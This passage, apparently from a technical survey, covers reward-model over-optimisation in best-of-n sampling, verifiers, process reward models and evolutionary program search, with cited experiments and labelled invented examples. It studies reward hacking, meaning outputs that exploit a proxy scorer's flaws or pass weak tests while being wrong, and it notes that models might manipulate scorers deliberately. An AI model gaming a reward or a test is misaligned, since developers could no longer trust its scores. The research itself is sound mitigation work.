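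With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 at n = 16 and reaches its maximum of 1.00 near n = 150. It then declines slowly, to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Halving β would double the maximum gain and move it to about n = 24 million. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore delay the decline until n is far larger than anyone would use in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000 samples, where its predictions held. This makes it more credible than a curve fitted after seeing all the results. But they have no derivation for it, and they could not find an equally good formula for the proxy scores.

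Both constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but four times as much data helped considerably. A larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

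The formula R = d(α − β log d) fitted the reinforcement learning results best. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its original distribution than best-of-n did for the same gain, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation across the two methods. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning lagged at first and then reached a slightly higher peak in gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

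They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, since independent normal errors alone cannot cause one. If so, developers could reduce the fall by collecting new labels on the model's current outputs and retraining the reward model. For reinforcement learning, they calculate that splitting training into k such rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming α and β stay the same across rounds. They did not test this prediction.

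### Newer reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with current models. Their gold model is based on Llama 3.3 and has 70 billion parameters, while their proxies are based on Qwen3 and have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chat models. About a third of the prompts were about programming. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which each proxy's choices had the highest gold score.

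The peak rose very slowly with the amount of preference data. Its height closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

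Aouad and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, ten times as much data would justify at most about ten times as many samples. Their fits describe the height of the peak but not how far the gold score drops after it.

In a smaller experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) trained three kinds of reward model on 40,000 comparisons and used each to select from up to 405 answers by 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selected answers the highest proxy scores of the three, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest scores, so a higher proxy score did not indicate a better reward model.

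The fall is easiest to see when the true reward is based on a known correct answer instead of a gold score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and selected answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model called OASST. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the 2025 Skywork-V2 series, which performed worse than OASST.

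Over-optimisation therefore still occurs with small reward models at a few hundred samples, but it is much less of a problem with stronger ones. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, selecting from n = 8,192 samples with each of three reward models larger than OASST still gave better accuracy than taking a single sample. A reward model with several billion parameters can still have rare flaws, but on these problems the flaws did not cancel the benefit of selection.

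### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same candidate. The developer trains them separately, for example from different random starting points, and combines their scores. Taking the mean reduces errors that only one model makes. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, because a candidate then needs a high score from every model. The developer can also subtract a penalty when the models disagree, since disagreement suggests the candidate is unlike their training data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles mainly as a way to estimate this uncertainty.

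None of these rules removes an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the true reward, an error shared by all the models, and an error of its own. If these parts are all independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, selecting the best of 16 outputs with one model gives an average true gain of 1.02. Averaging the scores of five models raises this to 1.19, and even an unlimited number would give only 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. Taking the lowest score doesn't help either when every model overrates the same answer.

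The models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same language model. If the human judges tended to choose longer answers, every model will probably learn that bias. *PIRA* (2025) summarises the experimental results as "partial robustness", citing studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of models. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one avoids the extra compute, but leaves no disagreement to measure.

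### Tuning the strength of selection

A developer can also keep a flawed reward model and limit how strongly its scores influence which output is chosen. Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments to test HedgeTune, a method that finds the level of influence at which the true reward is highest.

They first built a flaw into the proxy reward. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and set the proxy equal to the true reward, except that they reversed the ranking of the highest-scoring summaries. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. This confirms that tuning works when the flaw has the expected form, but it doesn't measure how often real reward models have such flaws.

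In their second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used trained proxies and a gold model from AlpacaFarm, a research simulator of human feedback. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell in some runs and fell from the start in others. In a few, it stayed flat or declined at first and improved only at large n. Where the gold score peaked, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak and then stayed almost level. Where it fell from the start, the best setting ignored the proxy and returned an ordinary sample.

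More data did not reliably help these small proxies. The gold score's rise and fall was most visible with little training data, while for some proxies trained on more data the score fell immediately. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors appeared earlier in those runs. Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, found steady gains from more data. The difference may come from model size or training, since the 44-million-parameter proxies went through their data five times and the Qwen3 proxies only once.

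If a developer calibrates HedgeTune using scores from a larger reward model or a language model judge as the true scores, the chosen setting will be only as good as those scores. The same applies to an ordinary search over settings.

### Staying close to typical outputs

InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more likely selection can make any output, which protects against rare answers with inflated scores. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-n on GSM8K, mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, and the harder mathematics problems in the MATH benchmark. For each question they drew 20,000 answers and simulated selection by resampling from them. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over unselected answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell gives the gain for best-of-n at n = 8,192, then the gain for InferenceTimePessimism with the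 same limit on samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism helps most clearly with OASST on GSM8K, where it prevents the loss that makes best-of-n worse than no selection. Many of the other differences between the two methods are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU. With Llama-RM they are practically equal.

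The comparison is also biased towards InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best value of its setting β but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who also tuned n might do about as well with best-of-n. Yu and colleagues, one of whom worked on both studies, write that InferenceTimePessimism rarely beats best-of-n with the best n. Its advantage is that drawing too many samples does much less harm. Huang and colleagues expect a larger benefit on tasks such as judging whole proofs, where the true reward has more than two values, but they did not test this in these experiments.

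### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs

A limit on probabilities treats all rare outputs alike, whether or not the reward model misjudges them. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar candidate, in a method they call caution. It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where programs explore by seeking out situations that a neural network predicts badly. Caution uses the same prediction error to avoid such situations:

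1. The developer samples typical answers from the language model and records the reward model's internal activations (the numbers in one of its hidden layers) for each answer.
2. A second, smaller network learns to predict these activations from the prompt and answer.
3. When a new candidate arrives, the program measures the squared error of this prediction. Answers unlike the training samples usually have larger errors.
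4. The program subtracts λ times the error from the candidate's proxy reward and returns the candidate with the highest result.

Training the second network requires prompts but no human labels, and calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the original score. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, MATH-500 (500 harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks from other fields). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512, with OASST as the reward model.

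| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Caution greatly reduced the fall on GSM8K, and the combined score beat the best result of the reward model alone. On the two unfamiliar test sets, however, the penalty worked best without the reward model, which meant choosing the most typical answer and ignoring OASST's scores. These results are therefore better evidence of how badly OASST did on those tasks than of how to correct a useful scorer.

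One example suggests why the penalty works. Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The right answer is 100. One response halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and reached 50 after a long, orderly explanation. It also ignored the instruction to put the final number after a special marker. The reward model ranked this response near the top of 1,000 candidates, and adding the penalty moved it almost to the bottom. The penalty may therefore work partly by favouring answers in the requested format, which would help less where wrong answers also follow the format.

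When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, the best accuracy on GSM8K was no higher than with the reward model alone. A more accurate predictor was not always better, probably because it also predicted well on unusual answers and so no longer distinguished them from ordinary ones. The method has a drawback in searches for new ideas, since a correct but original solution may look as unfamiliar as a flawed one.

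### Flaws that the gold model shares

The gold-model experiments treat the gold model's score as the true reward. Suppose the gold model overrates confident answers. The proxies learn this bias from its labels, and best-of-n selects increasingly confident answers as n grows. Both scores rise, which counts as an improvement in the experiment even if people would find the answers worse. A larger gold model or a better-trained proxy does not solve the problem, because a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would also copy its bias.

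Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the gap between labels and what people actually want. They also say that real reward models may make strongly correlated errors, which would make a second reward model a poor substitute for an independent judge. The measured fall therefore probably understates what people would see, at least for biases common to many reward models. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the fitted formulas might fail for models that can.

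Checking for over-optimisation before deployment has the same problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test based on how the reward model behaves among its highest scores, and states that the test requires independent verification of the truth. For chat replies, that means asking people to judge the selected answers, an expense the gold model was meant to avoid.

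## Experiments on problems whose answers can be checked

When a mathematics question has a known answer, or a program has a thorough test suite, researchers can compute the true reward of every sample without a gold model. When the selected sample is wrong, they can also tell whether the model produced no correct answer or the selection rule missed one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures these missed answers with the generation-verification gap, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample minus the share where the selected sample is correct.

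### How the scorers are built

Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They can miss mistakes on other inputs, and they sometimes reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, have test suites that can give different results when rerun on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems, partly because some problems have several correct outputs but the tests accept only one. Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter, but they work only on mathematics that someone has translated into a formal language.

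Cobbe and colleagues trained their outcome verifier, which learns from final-answer labels, to estimate after every token the probability that the solution is correct. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only the finished solution, but became more accurate. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that the verifier often relies on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

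Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on human labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For labelling, the researchers chose wrong solutions that their current process reward model scored highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

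Human labels are expensive, so later developers generated them automatically. *PRO-Step* (2026) cites Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM as examples. In the basic method, a program takes a solution up to a given step and has the model finish it several times. The step's label is the share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the right final answer. The label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step on a hard problem, eight rollouts will all fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a score of zero. A wrong step can get a good label if the model usually corrects the mistake later.

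Some scorers write a critique of a step before labelling it correct or incorrect, so a developer can read what the supposed error is. GenPRM, which *PRO-Step* also describes, is one example. A developer can also prompt a general language model to act as a judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that such judges accept many wrong answers, favour answers in certain positions and prefer their own outputs.

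### Three choices from the same ten answers

Suppose we ask a model ten times how many three-digit numbers can be made from the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 without repeating a digit. The right answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The verifier's scores in this example are invented.

| Final answer | Samples | Scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (allows repeated digits) | 4 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.90 |
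| 24 (correct) | 3 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 12 (leaves out the third digit) | 2 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 (ignores the order of the digits) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns 64, the most common answer. Best-of-ten returns 4, because one sample with that answer has the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the samples that give each answer and returns 24, which has the highest total.

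Weighted voting reduces the damage from a single overrated sample, but it can still choose a wrong answer that several samples share. If each of the four samples that answered 64 had scored 0.25 more, their total would have been 1.90 and they would have won. Cobbe and colleagues instead let only the highest-ranked samples vote. With 100 samples, accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted, and with 3,200 samples, when about the top 30 did. Combining votes and scores matters less when the scorer is good. Lightman and colleagues found that weighted voting with their process reward model was not noticeably better than best-of-n.

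### Searching over solution steps

In beam search, a program might keep the four best partial solutions and sample four possible next steps for each. A process reward model scores the 16 extended solutions, and the program keeps the best four and repeats. On a ten-step problem, the language model writes about 160 steps, roughly as many as in 16 complete solutions. Best-of-16 is therefore a fair comparison, though beam search calls the reward model more often.

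Monte Carlo tree search spreads its effort less evenly. In a common version, each round has four stages:

1. The program starts at the question and moves down the tree, always taking the branch with the highest value of Q + cP√N/(1 + m). Here Q is the branch's average score, P is the probability the language model gives it, N is the number of visits to the current node, m is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant.
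2. When it reaches the end of the explored path, the language model samples new steps.
3. A process reward model scores the new partial solution, or the language model completes it and a verifier scores the answer.
4. The program updates the average score of every branch on the path.

For example, suppose one branch has an average score of 0.6 after 20 visits and another has 0.4 after two, and the language model assigns them equal probability. With c = 1, their values are 0.71 and 1.18, so the program visits the second branch next. The program can therefore return to a branch with a low early score, whereas beam search can eliminate it permanently.

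Some tree-search programs record the best score found below a branch instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code, where running it gives a reliable score, and the average or sum for mathematics. Averaging noisy scores reduces the optimiser's curse.

Errors in step scores can accumulate when the scorer combines them. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the same rule. If a scorer gives every correct step a probability of 0.98, a correct five-step solution scores 0.90 and a correct 40-step solution scores 0.45. A five-step solution with one wrong step rated at 0.5 scores 0.46, so it ranks above the correct 40-step solution. Using the lowest step score would avoid this penalty on length, but a correct solution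 could then score badly because the scorer misjudged a single step.

Errors also accumulate when the program discards branches. If beam search keeps at least one sound partial solution 95% of the time at each step, a sound solution survives 10 steps 60% of the time and 20 steps only 36% of the time. Best-of-n avoids these repeated decisions because it scores only complete solutions, but it can't stop early when a solution goes wrong in the first line.

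### Results from 2021 to 2024

Cobbe and colleagues showed that choosing among sampled solutions could improve accuracy as much as a large increase in model size. On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model whose solutions were chosen by a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions were sampled per problem, and then fell. They suggested that larger sets of samples included more wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scored highly.

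Lightman and colleagues trained much stronger scorers from GPT-4 and tested them on 500 problems from MATH. With 1,860 solutions to choose from per problem, the process reward model was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. Its lead grew with the number of samples. Because the two scorers had been trained on different solutions, the researchers ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions and changed only the labels. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels. However, the large process reward model supplied these step labels rather than people, so this result depends on that model's accuracy.

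Brown and colleagues measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, grows with repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Lite, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On CodeContests, the small Gemma-2B model's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

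They fitted many of these curves with the formula c = exp(akᵇ), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are constants. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts coverage of 27% at five samples, close to the 29.6% they measured, and 65% at 1,000. The formula fits some tasks poorly, so the 65% figure is only a rough extrapolation.

High coverage helped little without a reliable way to check answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best accuracy from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The selection methods often failed to choose a correct answer even though the samples usually included one. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the recorded answer and found that over 90% were not lucky guesses but followed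 valid reasoning, which a better verifier could in principle detect.

### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to close this gap by combining many existing reward models and language model judges. They sampled answers to several tasks from Llama 3.3 70B and scored them with 33 verifiers of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a simple average gave the worst ones as much influence as the best. Weighting the verifiers by accuracy improved the success rate by up to 11.2 points over the simple average, but they calculated these weights using the right answers to the test questions. When they had labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

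Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified case, half the answers are correct, and three verifiers, A, B and C, make independent mistakes and are each equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, and all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Weaver converts the verifiers' scores to yes-or-no votes and removes poor verifiers, then solves a more general version of this problem. It needs a small labelled sample, typically five to ten questions, to estimate how common correct answers are.

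In the simplified case, if the two weaker verifiers, B and C, accept an answer and the strongest, A, rejects it, the answer has a 51% chance of being right. But if B and C share mistakes, as models in an ensemble often do, the calculation counts the same evidence twice and overestimates their accuracy.

Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on the reasoning and mathematics tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an improvement of 13.5% over majority voting, which uses no verifiers, and 17.1% over the simple average of verifier scores. This implies that averaging did worse than not using the verifiers at all. Running dozens of verifiers on every sample takes a lot of computation, so the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%, but it can also copy Weaver's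 mistakes.

### Search, plain sampling and reasoning models

Many reported gains from tree search come from unequal comparisons. Wei and colleagues find that papers on methods based on Monte Carlo tree search routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding (a single answer at temperature zero). Tree search uses far more computation than greedy decoding, so these gains don't establish that tree search beats best-of-n or voting. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way to report the computation used.

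Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared ways of using computation to answer MATH questions with PaLM 2, a Google model. They divided the questions into five levels by how often the model solved them, then chose the best procedure for each level. At some compute budgets, this approach nearly matched or beat best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation. Repeatedly revising one answer tended to work better on easier questions, while independent samples or search over steps helped on harder ones. The savings would be smaller in practice because the comparison left out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question.

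Snell and colleagues also compared the smaller model plus extra sampling with a model about 14 times as large, using equal total computation. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, extra sampling helped very little, probably because coverage was low, and the larger model was a better use of the computation.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best procedure depends on the model and the problem, and that it depends on the process reward model too. With a procedure chosen for each case, a 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model outscored the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Both tests consist of competition mathematics, where process reward models have had the most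 training, so the results are weak evidence that a small model with search can replace a large one on other tasks.

A reasoning model is trained to try approaches, check them and start again within a single long answer, which partly replaces a separate search program. In 2025 OpenAI compared two such models on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The earlier model, o1-ioi, used selection rules that engineers had written for the contest, and the later model, o3, scored higher without them. This shows that better training can improve scores more than elaborate selection rules do. It doesn't show that selection had become useless, because o3 was also a stronger model.

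Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, including reasoning models, on four datasets. No procedure was best everywhere, but for each type of model, accuracy with the best procedure rose as the computing budget grew. The reasoning models fell into two groups that differed in how answer quality varied with answer length and problem difficulty. A rule such as voting only among the shortest answers may therefore help one reasoning model and harm another.

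### Choosing n for each problem

Drawing the same number of samples for every problem wastes samples on easy ones. With a reliable test suite, the program can stop at the first candidate that passes. This takes an average of two samples if the model succeeds half the time and 100 if it succeeds 1% of the time. Majority voting can also stop early. If the first six of ten planned samples agree, the other four can't change the result.

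With a learned scorer, the program has to estimate whether another sample is likely to score higher. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) draws one batch, then uses the scores and the waiting time to decide whether to draw a second. If the best sample so far is at percentile u, written as a fraction, then m more samples raise the best percentile by an average of (1 − u) − (1 − uᵐ⁺¹)/(m + 1). Eight more samples raise it by 0.193 when u is 0.7, 0.032 when u is 0.9, and 0.0004 when u is 0.99. If a second batch must bring an expected gain of more than 0.016 to be justified, the program should continue when u is 0.7 or 0.9 and stop when it is 0.99. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the program then requires a larger expected gain.

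The true percentile is unknown, so the program predicts it from the scores using a model fitted to other prompts. In simulations on a benchmark of human preferences, the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with a lower combined total of samples and waiting time. The formula assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't apply to pass-or-fail tests.

These savings don't correct the scorer's errors. In the three-digit example, a program that stopped at the first score above 0.9 would return sample 4 as soon as the model wrote it, even if the next answers were all correct.

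### The ceiling set by wrongly accepted answers

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits the accuracy of repeated sampling. Suppose 10% of a model's samples are correct and all of them pass the tests, but 5% of the wrong samples pass too. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the accepted answers are correct.

A program that samples until an answer passes can return a correct answer at most 69% of the time, because each new attempt has the same odds. With one sample, it returns a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 4.5% of the time. These figures rise to 55% and 25% with ten samples, and to 68% and 31% with 30. More samples reduce the chance of returning nothing, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

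Better tests and better models both raise the ceiling. It rises to 92% if only 1% of wrong answers pass. If 5% of wrong answers pass, the ceiling is 95% for a model that is right half the time, but 17% for one that is right only 1% of the time. A test suite that is adequate for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to select programs and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge them. Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. Even with unlimited samples, some models would have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. One program meant to return the positive numbers in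 a list also converted decimals to integers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only integers.

Wrongly accepted programs also became more common as the number of attempts rose, even though each attempt is independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model gets 80% of samples right on half the tasks and 1% right on the other half, and 5% of wrong programs pass. With one attempt per task, 7% of the accepted programs are wrong. With up to 100 attempts, almost every hard task also produces an accepted program, and 42% of all accepted programs are wrong.

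The right number of attempts therefore depends on how much damage a wrong program does. If a correct program scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, the average score per task in this example falls from 0.29 with one attempt to −1.11 with 100. Using the same scores on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. When the penalty for a wrong program was smaller, some models benefited from many more attempts, and they could not explain why the models differed so much. They also assumed that any program passing the larger test suite was correct, so the true share of wrong programs may be higher.

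Brown and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite's own tests both to find a successful attempt and to grade it. So their 56% coverage is an upper limit for someone who must write new tests before knowing the correct fix, and whose tests may miss errors.

The ceiling applies to a program that returns one accepted answer without comparing it with the others. If accepted answers to a mathematics problem are correct 69% of the time, a vote among many of them will almost certainly return the correct answer. For code, a program can count votes by running the accepted candidates on new inputs and grouping those that behave alike. Voting works only if correct answers outnumber each particular mistake. On the hard tasks in the example, only 17% of accepted programs are correct, so voting would choose a wrong program if many of them shared the same bug.

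*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related test in mathematics. The researchers read solutions that an automatic check of the final answer had marked correct, and found that some contained faulty reasoning. Automatic and human grading still differed at every number of samples, both when selecting among complete solutions and when searching over steps. Faulty solutions were more common on harder problems, and general models produced them more often than models specialised in mathematics. This supports the finding that extra sampling doesn't remove false acceptances, though faulty reasoning may be harmless to a user who needs only the final answer.

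### Verifiers on other subjects

Lightman and colleagues tested whether their scorers, trained on MATH, also worked on science and mathematics exams too recent for the language model to have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were right, with each answer chosen from 100 samples. The AP exams are for American high-school students, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.

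| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |

The process reward model did best on every exam. The outcome verifier beat majority voting only on the competition, whose questions most resemble MATH, and did worse than majority voting on the other three exams. Each exam has few questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The results are still good evidence that step-by-step scoring can transfer to nearby subjects such as chemistry and physics, whose exams also involve many calculations.

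Transfer to harder mathematics has been less successful. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better. A scorer trained on one level of difficulty may learn which steps usually appear in good solutions at that level, which is less useful when the mistakes are subtler.

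Changing the generator can cause similar problems even when the subject stays the same. Snell and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, which contains solutions by GPT-4, and used it to score solutions by PaLM 2. Best-of-n easily found wrong solutions with high scores. They attributed this to the difference between the two models' outputs and replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that learned scorers are fragile because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so even a slight rewording usually produces a text that the scorer never saw in training, and the score can change substantially.

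Developers now often train scorers for particular fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols and cites separate process reward models for science and medicine. *PRO-Step* checks reasoning that uses retrieved documents. It has to check whether each step follows logically and, unlike most scorers for mathematics, whether the documents support it.

A scorer for several fields also needs labelling rules that suit all of them. *VersaPRM* (2025) labels a step good only if it is correct, fits the preceding steps, takes a reasonable approach and is easy to verify. It labels a step bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references. This makes the labels more reliable, but a scorer trained on them may learn to reject correct steps because they are hard to check. Such steps are likely to be common in specialist work, where users most need a verifier.

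## Evolutionary search over programs, compared with plain sampling

Unlike best-of-n, evolutionary search builds on earlier high-scoring candidates. Developers use it mostly for programs, which a computer can run and score. Most experiments measure how high a score the search reaches within a given budget. For a mathematical construction that the evaluator checks exactly, that score is also the true reward. A high-scoring scheduling program still has to work on later jobs that weren't used to score it.

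### The evolutionary loop

The user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which is typically a naive solution, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains for AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. The user typically also provides the evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and gives it a score (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls it the fitness function). The search then repeats five steps:

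1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier candidates. It may always take the best one, or choose at random and favour high scores.
2. It writes a prompt containing the task, the parent's code and usually its score. Many systems add a few other programs from the archive as inspiration.
3. The model replies with an edit, which is either a complete new version or changes to particular lines.
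4. The evaluator runs the edited program. A program that crashes, takes too long or breaks a rule of the task gets no useful score.
5. The search program adds the new candidate to the archive if it meets the rules for entry. In AlphaEvolve, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs return to the database.

The prompt changes during the search, so the distribution of new candidates changes too. Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and the model has a 10% chance of making each one. Independent sampling produces all five together in 1 of 100,000 attempts. If the score rises with every improvement, a search that keeps each one needs about ten attempts per improvement, or 50 in total. This advantage disappears if the score rises only when all five are in place, because a program with two of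 them then scores no higher than a program with none.

### One candidate through two rounds

Circle packing is a common test problem. The task is to place 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program outputs two coordinates and a radius for each circle, or 78 numbers in total. The evaluator checks that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap and that every circle lies inside the square, then adds up the radii.

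The run below is invented, but the scores in the table are correct for the arrangements described. The starting program uses 26 places in a six-by-six grid. In the first round, the model writes three edited versions of the program.

| Program | Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 places of a six-by-six grid, each radius 1/12 | 2.167 |
| A | Staggered rows of five, each radius 1/11 | 2.364 |
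| B | Five-by-five grid with a tiny extra circle in one gap | 2.541 |
| C | The starting grid with every radius raised to 0.1 | None, because circles overlap |

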